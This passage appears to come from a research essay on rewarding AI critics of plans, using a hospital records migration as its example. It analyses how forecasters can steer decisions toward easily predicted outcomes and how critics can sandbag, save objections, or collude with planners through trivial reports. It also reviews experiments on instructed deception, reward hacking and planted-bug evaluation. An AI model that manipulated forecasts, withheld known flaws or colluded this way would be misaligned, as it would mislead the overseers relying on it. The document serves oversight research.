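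Even honest forecasters score better on some events than on others. Under the logarithmic rule, they expect a score of −0.69 on a coin toss, −0.56 on an event with a 25% chance and −0.06 on one with a 1% chance. This is harmless in weather forecasting because the forecast doesn't change the weather. But a forecast about a plan can decide which event takes place, so the forecaster may prefer the event that is easier to predict.

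Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, works through an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). A decision maker will pick whichever of two options has the better forecast. The first has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to the first option and expects a score of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second. The forecaster has described the second option accurately, so it expects

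0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

Nothing exposes the lie about the first option, because nobody tries it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that a single forecaster is honest about the chosen option and that the decision maker gets the option it would most prefer. A scoring rule is symmetric if the scores would stay the same when the outcomes swapped labels, so it contains no judgement about which outcomes are good.

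For the hospital, cancelling is probably the more predictable choice, since next weekend would be much like the last one. If an allergy accident has a 1% chance without the move and a 30% chance with it, an honest critic expects a score of −0.06 if the board cancels and −0.61 if it goes ahead. A critic rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason to get plans stopped, even though its reward doesn't depend directly on the verdict. The bias can also be toward going ahead. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes an adviser that prefers an option that is certain to end badly to a better one with an uncertain result.

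Rewarding the critic for improving on the board's own estimate, as suggested earlier, has a related weakness. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed and the solar forecast is never tested. If the expert also falsely claims that wind can't succeed, the company picks solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic rule. Similarly, a critic that has found the gap in the allergy warnings might exaggerate the dangers of postponing so that the move goes ahead and the critic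 is rewarded for its correction.

### Running some of the stopped plans

The most direct solution is to run a few of the plans that look bad. Chen and Kash (2011) proved in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The simplest such rule divides an ordinary score by the probability with which the decision maker chose the option. An option with a 5% chance of being chosen is scored only one time in twenty on average, but its score is then multiplied by twenty. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the forecaster's expected score is the same as if every option were run and scored separately, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice.

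Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for more. Giving every option some chance of being chosen is also necessary in a market where forecasters revise a shared forecast in turn, and nearly always necessary with a single forecaster.

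The weighting needs care when there are several forecasters. In one scheme that Chen and Kash examined, the shared forecast correctly gave two options an 80% and a 70% chance of success. The next forecaster did best by changing both figures to 75%, so the decision maker could no longer tell which option was better. The scheme in the 2014 paper avoids this by weighting every forecast by the odds used in the final choice. The decision maker can set those odds after reading the forecasts, as long as none is zero.

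Suppose the board runs 5% of the plans it would otherwise stop. Rewards of 10 and −5 become 200 and −100, given only when a plan runs. A fabrication still loses the critic 5 on average, but penalties are rare, which weakens training just as rare audits do. Patients are also put at risk. If each of these plans would give one patient a dangerous drug, as in the earlier estimate for the warning gap, the board would expose one patient for every 20 such plans, solely to discourage the critic from fabricating.

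A smaller chance protects patients but makes the payments more extreme. At one in a thousand, they become 10,000 and −5,000. A board would also find it hard to follow through because, as Hudson points out, people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If the draw told the hospital to switch off its allergy warnings, the board would presumably refuse, and the test would not deter a critic that predicted the refusal.

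### Scoring a forecast of something else

The board could instead score the critic on something the board will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy, which must be verifiable and correlated with how good the option is. Since the score no longer depends on the choice, the decision maker can always take the option that looks best.

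The hospital could use a rehearsal on a copy of the pharmacy database as its proxy. Suppose the rehearsal loses alerts in 80% of the cases where the real move would lose them, and in 10% of the cases where it wouldn't. A critic that is 95% sure the real move would lose alerts should forecast a 76.5% chance that the rehearsal will (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95). The board can convert that forecast back to the critic's 95% for the real move, as it would with a forecast of a judge's verdict.

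An unreliable proxy weakens the critic's incentive to investigate. Under the quadratic rule, the critic's expected reward for correcting the board's estimate is multiplied by the square of the difference between the two rates, here 0.7², or 0.49. In the earlier example, correcting the board from 5% to 95% had an expected reward of 0.81. With the rehearsal, that falls to 0.40.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe three sources for the proxy. The decision maker may have independent evidence. If not, it can give one adviser a share of the eventual profit in return for evidence, or collect evidence from two people, rewarding them for agreeing but penalizing blind agreement. The last two methods fail if those supplying the proxy collude with the forecasters, which would be a worry if all of them were copies of one AI model.

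In a simulation of the first version, each learning agent had a clue about one of two options. The clues were right two thirds of the time, and the agents forecast the decision maker's own clue, which served as the proxy. After training, the choices were about as good as those of a statistical model with access to everything the agents knew. However, the proxy was as informative as the agents' own clues, and a hospital couldn't assume that its proxy would be.

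Della Penna considers a company migrating a production system, a case close to the hospital's, and suggests scoring advisers with hidden tests, execution traces and later audits. As with the separate evaluator described earlier, the critic's own report must not influence the score. Even then, the critic is rewarded only for harms that these proxies can detect. A rehearsal on a copied database would never show a tired nurse overlooking an allergy, so a critic trained on rehearsals would not be rewarded for reporting that danger.

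### Giving the critic a share of the result

Another approach is to pay the adviser a fixed fraction of the value the decision maker ends up with, without trying to find out what the stopped plan would have done. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies contracts of this kind. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't apply to them, because the scoring rule depends on which outcomes are good and so isn't symmetric.

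Suppose the hospital values the move at −50 with the warning gap, at 20 if the planner repairs the gap, and at 0 if the move is cancelled. The critic receives a tenth of the value.

| Plan | What the critic files | What happens | Critic's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | The move goes ahead with the gap | −5 |
| Original | Warning gap | The planner repairs the plan and the move goes ahead | 2 |
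| Original | Sale of records | The board cancels | 0 |
| Repaired | Nothing | The move goes ahead | 2 |
| Repaired | Sale of records | The board cancels | 0 |

On the repaired plan, the fabricated objection now earns the critic a negative reward. On the original plan, it still earns more than silence, because cancelling a dangerous move is better than letting it happen, but the true objection earns the most.

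Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for the contract with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far the decision maker falls short of what it could achieve with full knowledge of its advisers and full control over them. With n advisers, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit. A single adviser gets half, and regret is at most half the value of the best information. With nine advisers, each gets a tenth, and the limit on regret rises to nine tenths of that value. These fractions matter less for an AI critic, because its training reward is a number that doesn't come out of the hospital's budget.

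The board can learn only a limited amount this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a scheme which keeps an adviser's recommendation honest can strictly reward only information about which option is best and what its expected value is. It can't reward the adviser for giving the right probability of a particular outcome. The critic in the table has a reason to describe the warning gap because the planner can then repair it. If the gap were impossible to repair, the critic would earn just as much for saying "cancel" as for giving a full explanation.

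They also conclude that, with several advisers, none should be able to profit when the project goes badly, as a short-seller does when a share price falls. A critic paid 10 whenever a predicted harm occurs would profit in this way. If the board can confirm the objection from documents beforehand, this problem largely disappears, because the critic can be paid without the harm happening.

The main difficulty is putting a value on the result. The board could do this afterwards instead of writing down all its priorities in advance, but it would still have to weigh an injured patient against a saving on software. Hudson adds that some outcomes may change the decision maker's preferences or its ability to report honestly. The critic's reward would also omit any harm that nobody notices, such as a secret sale of records. The result also depends on the planner, the supplier and luck, so the reward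 is a noisy measure of whether any one objection was worth making.

### Two forecasters competing on accuracy

Hudson's solution keeps the scoring rule symmetric and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster predicts the outcome of every option. After the decision, each receives its accuracy score for the chosen option minus the other forecaster's score, so their rewards sum to zero.

The two forecasters don't compete over the verdict, as the critic and planner do, so neither gains when the board rejects a plan. Each gains only by being more accurate than its rival about whatever the board does. If the board picks an option that is easy to predict, both scores rise equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

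The board also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one forecaster again gives the first option a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%. The board believes the second forecaster and chooses that option. The dishonest forecaster's expected accuracy score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.22 to the honest one.

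Hudson's theorem covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no forecaster can do better by changing its report alone, the board takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that option. The proof starts from the fact that everyone's expected score is zero in equilibrium, since any forecaster can secure at least that by copying a rival. Then it rules out two kinds of lie:

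- Suppose a forecaster has made an option look better than the best one really is, and the board chooses it. A rival can tell the truth about that option without changing the choice, because the board still believes the rosier forecast. The rival's expected score is then above zero, so this was not an equilibrium.
- Suppose a forecaster has made the best option look worse than it is. A rival can describe it honestly, the board will believe the rival and choose it, and the rival again expects more than zero.

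Hudson also proves that any symmetric scheme with these guarantees must be zero-sum between the forecasters, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantees by accident. For options the board doesn't take, a forecaster gains nothing by lying but usually loses nothing either. If the board is willing to choose at random among several acceptable options, the forecasters have to be honest about all of them. The board can give catastrophic options zero probability, which Chen and Kash's scheme doesn't allow.

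Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight options and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately let models learn from the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Without the contest, the models became more accurate about the chosen option, but their accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the contest, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

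In a second experiment, the contest also removed manipulation that models had already learned. It worked best when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, removing the manipulation faster and more fully than training in which forecasts had no influence on the decision. A contest between identical forecasts did no better than that training.

The assumption that everyone has the same information is a serious limitation for a critic that looks for omissions. If only one of the hospital's forecasters notices the warning gap, the other will predict a better outcome for the move, and the board will believe that prediction. The mistaken forecaster can expect to lose the contest afterwards, but by then the patients will have gone without the warnings. Averaging the two forecasts would give some weight to the one that accounts for the gap, and Hudson proves that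 averaging also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. If neither forecaster notices the gap, both score the same and the contest doesn't reveal it.

### A trial, a rehearsal and past migrations

The hospital could combine these ideas with smaller tests of a suspect plan, such as trying the move on one of its 20 wards first. A trial can confirm that the alerts lapse on that ward and show for how long, but it is a poor test of whether patients get hurt. If the full move would give one patient a dangerous drug, the expected number of such patients on one ward is 0.05, and a trial has a 95% chance of finding none. The board would need about 60 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

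The same trial is more informative about the inflated claim. If "dozens" meant 24 deaths across the hospital, the expected number in one ward would be 1.2, and there would be only a 30% chance of a trial without a death. A trial without deaths would favour the accurate claim over the inflated one by about three to one. In practice the board would have a pharmacist check every prescription during the trial, which protects patients but keeps the board from observing the harm. The board could count the dangerous prescriptions the pharmacist catches and use that number as a proxy.

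Trials also make random testing easier to accept. If the board sent a quarter of its stopped plans to a one-ward trial, it would multiply the critic's payments by 4 instead of 20, and the expected number of patients exposed per stopped plan would fall from 0.05 to 0.0125. The critic would have to forecast the result of the trial rather than of the full move, so the scheme wouldn't reward it for predicting harms that appear only at full scale, such as a shortage of pharmacists when all 20 wards need help at once. As with audits, the board should choose the plans at random.

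A rehearsal on a copy of the system is safer, and the board can run one for every plan, including those it stops. Staff could enter prescriptions for invented patients with known allergies and see whether an alert appears. The rehearsal would settle the claims about the 36 hours and the password resets if the copy matches the real system. It can't show how often tired staff would miss an allergy without the alert.

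Past migrations at other hospitals provide real outcomes that the critic can't influence because they have already happened. A developer can show the critic the original description of each plan, ask for forecasts and score them with an ordinary scoring rule. The record also gives rough limits on how common a harm is. If 40 comparable moves had caused no serious allergy accident, the rate would probably be below about 7%. But the record contains only moves that somebody approved. If other hospitals cancelled or repaired the plans with the most dangerous gaps, the remaining gaps will be less dangerous on average than gaps in general, and a critic trained on them will learn to underestimate the danger.

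A good record on past cases doesn't show that a critic will be honest when its forecast affects the decision. Hudson writes that manipulation could arise, among other ways, when a model is trained only on historical data and then deployed where it can detect that its forecasts can change the outcome.

None of these tests would settle the claim that the supplier may sell patient records. A one-ward trial would hand over some records, but a sale could come years later. A rehearsal would not show what the supplier intends, and past cases include only the sales that somebody discovered. The board could still ask the critic for a narrower claim that a lawyer can check whether or not the move goes ahead, such as the claim that the contract allows the supplier to sell records.

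## Critics that hold back what they know

Every method of checking and settling claims starts with a critic's objection. A lawyer, for example, can check the supplier's contract only if somebody raises the possibility of a sale. If the critic returns an empty report on the pharmacy move, the board can't tell whether the description is complete, because the critic may have looked and found nothing, not looked, or found the gap in the allergy warnings and kept quiet.

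### Why a report might be empty

There are at least six explanations, and pay can directly cause four of them.

| Why the critic says nothing | At the hospital | Pay that encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't see the harm | It doesn't know that losing the alerts is dangerous | None |
| Looking costs more than it pays | It skips the supplier's long schedule | Absolute pay when few plans have omissions |
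| The charge for a rejected claim is too high | It is 80% sure of the gap but needs to be 93% sure | Absolute pay with a charge near the top of the workable range |
| It is saving the objection | It reports one harm now and another when the plan comes back | Zero-sum pay on successive drafts, or absolute pay with a limited budget for each draft |
| It has an understanding with the planner | It ignores the gap, and the planner leaves it easier things to find | Flat absolute pay, or a bonus that both sides share |
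| It has an aim of its own | It favours the supplier | None, but pay may not change its behaviour |

Sandbagging means deliberately reporting less than one knows or could find, so the term covers every row except the first. Raising the reward helps when a critic holds back to save effort on searching or to avoid a charge. It can't give the critic knowledge it lacks, and a critic with another aim may not respond to it. Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least occasionally, so if a critic never objects to anything about the supplier, training has no such objection to reward.

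Some silence is what the developer wants. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained a reviewer for its coding system, Codex. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy reviewer. A finding is worth showing when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

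Suppose the hospital's board loses 2 points whenever it checks an objection and another 5 if the objection is a false alarm. A critic that is 60% sure of a harm worth 10 points should report it, since the expected gain is (0.6 × 10) − 2 − (0.4 × 5) = 2 points. It should keep quiet about the password resets even if it is certain of them, because they are worth only 1 point and the board loses 2 by checking. At 30% confidence, it should withhold the harm worth 10 points but report one worth 100. A critic trained to be selective without regard to severity would withhold both.

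Saving objections for later takes more foresight. Suppose the board wants short reports, so it halves both the reward and the charge for the second claim on each draft. In the earlier example with the moderate judge, a true claim earned 5.5 on average. A critic that has found two real omissions therefore expects 8.25 if it files both now, and 11 if it files one now and the other on the next draft. Waiting earns more on average if the chance of another draft is above one half. But if the critic waits and the board approves the first draft, the board never hears the second objection.

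Zero-sum rewards can also lead the critic to hold back objections when the board votes on each draft separately. Once one objection has turned every vote, the critic gains more by saving a second for the revision. In both cases, the critic has a reason to hold back only if it is trained on its total reward over several drafts, rather than on each draft alone. The developer can remove this incentive by reducing the reward for any objection the critic could have raised earlier.

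### Buying silence with easy objections

Under absolute rewards, an AI planner can bribe a critic by giving it easy omissions to report. Suppose the same planner and critic work on a series of plans. The planner gains 12 if a serious omission goes unreported and loses 1 for each trivial omission the critic reports. The critic's reward is flat, averaging 5.5 for any true claim, serious or trivial. In each plan, the planner hides one serious harm and two trivial ones.

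| What happens | Planner's gain per plan | Critic's gain per plan |
|---|---|---|
| The planner discloses everything | 0 | 0 |
| The critic reports only the trivial omissions | 10 | 11 |
| The critic reports all three | −2 | 16.5 |

With only one plan to review, the critic earns the most by reporting all three. But suppose the planner then discloses everything in later plans, leaving the critic nothing to earn. If v is the chance that another plan follows, staying quiet about the serious harm earns an expected total of 11 ÷ (1 − v), while reporting it earns 16.5 once. Staying quiet therefore earns more when v is above one third. The planner has reason to respond this way because disclosing everything is its best option against a critic that reports everything.

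The board would see a busy critic whose reports were all confirmed, and would probably trust it more than one that reported a single serious harm and then found nothing for months.

Rewarding the critic by severity makes this arrangement harder to sustain. In the earlier example of such a reward, reporting the password resets lost the critic 0.8 on average, so the planner couldn't keep it quiet by letting it report trivial omissions like that. The planner would have to let it report more serious ones, which the board would then hear about.

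Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive for the planner and critic to collude, because their rewards add up to one on every plan and no arrangement can raise both. Giving the critic a share of the plan's result is weaker protection, since harms that nobody notices don't lower that share. No reward scheme rules out cooperation toward a goal outside the rewards. If one model plays both roles, its two copies may favour the same outcome and predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating.

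OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the reviewer is more lenient toward code the model wrote. They have no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to code changes. People changed the code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on changes written by people. The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of code may contain different bugs.

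A second test used bugs that people had already confirmed. With a smaller thinking budget, the reviewer missed more of these bugs in both kinds of code, but its performance fell faster on code written by the model. The model may find its own mistakes harder to see, which would be a lack of ability rather than collusion with the planner. Either way, the test can't detect whether the reviewer stayed silent about bugs that the human reviewers also missed.

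### Critics told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested whether zero-sum rewards can overcome an instruction to deceive. They told the planner to give wrong answers to the maths problems. In one version, which used the weakened judge, they also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones.

At first the planner and the critic both followed their instructions, though not always well. The planner made unexplained leaps and sometimes gave itself away, in one case writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The critic was vague and pedantic, often missed blatant errors, and conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. This behavior is close to the silence about known flaws that should worry a board.

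After training, the planner ignored its misleading instructions and solved the problems, with roughly the same peak accuracy as in debates without them. The critic made up arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates. This is consistent with the zero-sum reward, which discourages a critic from defending wrong answers but not from attacking right ones.

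Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than an aim acquired in earlier training, and they leave tests of such aims to future work.

A stronger test rewards deception directly. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* did this for a planner in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The planner gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words until it hits a bad one. An overseer scores the clue. In one version, the overseer ignores two of the four bad words, as a board might overlook some of a plan's risks. The planner earned extra reward for clues that the overseer rated highly but a faultless overseer would have rated low.

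| Oversight | Planner's extra reward for deceiving | Good words actually guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent overseer alone | No | 2.78 |
| Negligent overseer alone | Yes | 1.73 |
| Negligent overseer with a critic | No | 2.95 |
| Negligent overseer with a critic | Yes | 2.87 |

The critic, which trained alongside the planner, predicted that the program would guess a particular bad word before one of the planner's targets. The overseer could check this small forecast of an omitted consequence with one query, and it no longer had to come up with the bad words itself. The critic didn't help an overseer that identified every bad word but underestimated the danger of some.

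Only the planner had an incentive to deceive. Similarly rewarding the critic for harms that it leaves out and the overseer misses would show whether a reward scheme still works when the critic deliberately withholds what it knows.

### What models recognise but don't report

To tell whether a silent critic is withholding a problem or doesn't know about it, researchers need some evidence of what the critic knows. Saunders and colleagues made an early attempt to get this evidence in 2022. They trained each model to write answers, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and write critiques. Because one model learned all three tasks, it should have had the same knowledge when writing critiques as when judging answers.

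They then had the model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer was flawed. The other used its written critiques, with a person deciding whether they were valid and how severe the flaws were. If the yes-or-no judgement picks better answers than the critiques do, the model seems to detect flaws that it doesn't describe in its critiques.

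This happened with summaries of short texts and with a type of logic puzzle. On the summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. On addition and a reading test, the critiques did better than the yes-or-no judgements. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models might have relevant knowledge they don't express as critiques.

The gap doesn't prove that the models were withholding what they knew. The researchers point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without knowing where. The models also had no reward for keeping quiet, since they had learned by imitating human examples.

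Yes-or-no judgements can also understate what a model knows. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes separate models trained to classify code as tampered with or not. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. A critic may therefore be able to describe a flaw in writing that it would miss in a yes-or-no judgement.

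*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, allows the comparison on harder material, with worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's account of what is wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The best model tested named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. In another test, OpenAI's o3 was also given the correct solution, and o3 agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time. So part of the shortfall comes from disagreement over which error is the first.

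Changing the instructions is a simpler way to find out whether a critic could have said more. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 scientific papers and had two open-weight models review them. Each planted error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. The models reported 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims.

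The models could therefore find some of the errors they had left out, which suggests a lack of effort. They may be unable to find the other 78%, or may need a better instruction to do so. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model found a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Both models are well behind the current frontier, so the rates are weak evidence about today's critics, but the comparison of instructions is easy to repeat on any model.

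A critic's working notes offer more direct evidence. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to keep a log of claims to verify, open questions and findings as it reads a paper. The model must cite log entries for every strength or weakness in its final review. Its reviews identified 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best rival system. A human audit found that the cited entries supported 98.3% of the points in the reviews, and that 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper.

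A hospital could use such a log to look for harms that the critic noted but left out of its report. This would work best if the log didn't affect the critic's reward, because penalizing the critic for differences between the log and the report would give it a reason to leave those harms out of the log too.

### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

All these comparisons depend on knowing what the critic should have found. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* is the main model for arranging that. In 2024, OpenAI used planted bugs both to test and to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. The procedure had four steps:

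1. A contractor took a piece of code written by ChatGPT and inserted a subtle bug.
2. The contractor wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this check strictly.
3. The same contractor ranked three model-written critiques and the explanation from step 2. They also rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, quibbled, or described a problem that didn't exist.
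4. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing code without help, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. On natural bugs, they also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons, which OpenAI attributes partly to CriticGPT producing fewer quibbles and invented problems.

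CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. But the critics did not significantly help people choose between a right and a wrong solution to hard competition problems, apparently because the critics couldn't find the bugs either.

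The team also trained critics only on unmodified code. In an automated version of the evaluation, these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers had reason to expect trouble, because raters may reward style, struggle to verify an obscure claim, or fail to notice what a critique has missed, and because many answers have no serious bug to find. Contractors also agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to, and the team suspects this produced a worse reward model.

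Raters of plans would face more severe versions of the same problems. A hospital manager comparing two critiques of an unmodified plan has no list of its real omissions, and may prefer the more polished critique. A manager who knows that someone removed the section on allergy warnings can easily see which critique points out the gap.

Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. To a user, this would look the same as deliberate concealment, though it wasn't deliberate. A critic trained on missing safety warnings might similarly stop mentioning privacy.

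### Planting omissions in plans

For plans, the critic's developer can start with a full impact statement, such as those many governments require for large building projects. The developer deletes one disclosed consequence, gives the critic the shortened statement, and rewards it for identifying the missing consequence.

Suppose another hospital has moved its pharmacy records and published a statement listing 12 side effects, including a gap in allergy warnings. The developer removes that effect and any other sentence that reveals it, such as a budget line for "extra pharmacists while alerts are off". The developer keeps the supplier's schedule, because the critic needs some facts to infer that the alerts will stop. Alharbi was similarly careful to leave the evidence against each planted error in the paper. A specialist should then confirm that a reader could infer the missing effect.

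The reward rule needs to allow for real harms that were missing even from the original statement. If the critic reports one, it won't match the deleted text, and penalizing the critic for it would teach it to report only the kinds of harm that statements usually contain. The developer can send unmatched claims to the ordinary checking process, or neither reward nor penalize them. Some statements should stay intact, or the critic will learn that there is always something to find.

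An intact statement is also only a forecast, so rewarding the critic for identifying a deleted line teaches it to predict what the authors wrote, which may differ from what happened. If someone later checked the plan's effects, the developer can delete consequences that are known to have occurred. The statement should also be newer than the critic's training data, because the critic may otherwise have read the original.

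*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) is a close existing test, since a grant proposal is a plan. It reports that models caught some kinds of planted flaw far more often than others, and did best when they read a proposal one section at a time. They almost never caught unclear wording, which is among human reviewers' most common complaints. The paper attributes this to training that teaches models to fill in gaps and resolve ambiguity instead of questioning them. A critic that reads a plan this way might assume that the alerts stay on because a sensible hospital would keep them on.

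The main weakness of planting is that deleting a sentence leaves a different kind of gap from a natural omission. The rest of the statement was written by somebody who knew about the harm, and its numbering, emphasis or precautions may still reveal that. A planner that overlooked the harm would leave no such traces, and one that was hiding it might remove them more thoroughly than the developer did. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: their mix of natural model errors and artificial flaws may differ from the errors of a deceptive model.

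A critic that can recognise planted omissions can pass every test that uses them and still withhold omissions it notices in real plans. Suppose it reports 6 of 10 planted omissions, then reports 12 real ones in a set of new plans. If it reports real omissions at the same 60% rate, the new plans contain about 20. If it reports only 30% of them, the plans contain about 40, and the estimate based on the test is 20 too low.

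A developer can check whether shortening a statement leaves detectable traces by training a classifier to tell shortened statements from intact ones, as OpenAI did with tampered code. Small classifiers struggled to detect OpenAI's planted bugs, which suggests that the tampering left no obvious traces. Larger classifiers did better. The classifier should be at least as capable as the critic, because a weaker one could miss traces that the critic can detect.

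### Estimating what two critics both missed

Another estimate needs no planting. Suppose two critics review the same plan separately. After checking, the first has 12 real omissions and the second has 10, with 6 on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's omissions. If it finds half of all omissions, its 10 must be half of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the critics have reported 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different omissions, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

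With numbers this small, the result is rough. One match fewer would raise the estimate of unseen omissions from 4 to 7, and one more would lower it to about 2. The claims also need checking before the formula is applied. If each list contained two extra undetected fabrications, the formula would give 14 × 12 ÷ 6 = 28 instead of 20.

A larger problem is that the method assumes that the critics miss things independently. Critics with similar training tend to find the same obvious omissions and miss the same obscure ones. Their lists then overlap a lot, which makes the search look nearly complete. Suppose a plan has 30 omissions. Each critic has an 80% chance of finding any of the 15 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 15 hard ones. On average:

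- each critic finds 13.5
- they have 9.75 in common
- the estimate is 13.5² ÷ 9.75, or about 18.7

The critics report an average of 17.25 different omissions between them, which leaves almost 13 unreported, but the board would conclude that only one or two are left. If both critics have the same chance pᵢ of finding omission i, the estimated total is about (Σpᵢ)² ÷ Σpᵢ². This is never more than the true total, and equals it only if every omission is equally easy to find.

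Using critics from different companies may not solve this. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared models from several developers with people on the weaknesses they named in scientific papers. Every model criticised writing quality less often than people did, by 5.3 to 11.8 percentage points. Unclear wording was also the flaw that the grant reviewers almost never caught, so many models may share this blind spot.

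Deliberate silence has the same effect on the estimate. If a high penalty leads both critics to withhold the same uncertain harm, or if both are colluding with the planner, the harm appears on neither list and the formula can't count it. A pharmacist would make a better second critic than another copy of the same model. With two similar critics, the board should treat the estimate of 4 unseen omissions as a minimum, though with counts this small, chance could still make it too high.

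### How well models foresee side effects

The first explanation for a critic's silence is that it can't see the harm. Whether this is true depends on how well current models predict the effects of plans, but recent studies mostly measure related skills.

AI reviewers can be good at finding serious flaws in a finished document. In *PRISM* (2026), the most thorough AI system reviewing scientific papers found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. None of the systems invented a critical flaw, although all invented minor ones. A reviewer can find many such flaws by comparing one part of a paper with another, but this method won't reveal the effects of moving a pharmacy's records if the plan leaves them out.

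Predicting the effects of a policy is closer to what a critic of plans has to do. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on cases from published research in economics and social science, and found that the models failed systematically when the real effect was counter-intuitive. A critic would be most useful in these cases, because a board can often think of the intuitive effects itself.

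*GPS-Bench* (2026) observes that people usually judge AI simulations of policy by whether they look plausible, and rarely score them against what happened. A critic rewarded for plausibility could learn to name the harms that readers expect.

There is better data on the side effects that AI agents cause. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something that the user hadn't authorised, such as contacting the wrong person or changing the wrong record. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. The rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed a similar share of tasks.

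These figures count side effects that happened, whether or not the agent foresaw them. With a small change, the benchmark could test foresight. Before each run, a critic would read the agent's intended steps and list the unauthorised effects it expects. Comparing that list with the benchmark's automatic check of the agent's actions would give the critic's precision and recall without a human judge. Testing the critic on agents built from its own model and from other models would also show whether it reports less when it reviews a copy of itself.

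## How the number of objections wears out the judge

A critic that files every objection it can may also leave a board badly informed, because someone has to read and check them all. Suppose the hospital's board has time to check four objections before it decides on the pharmacy move, and the critic has nine it could file. The critic's confidence is 90% for the first objection, 80% for the second, and so on down to 10% for the ninth. The board's checks are accurate, but it can't tell in advance which objections are valid, so it picks four at random.

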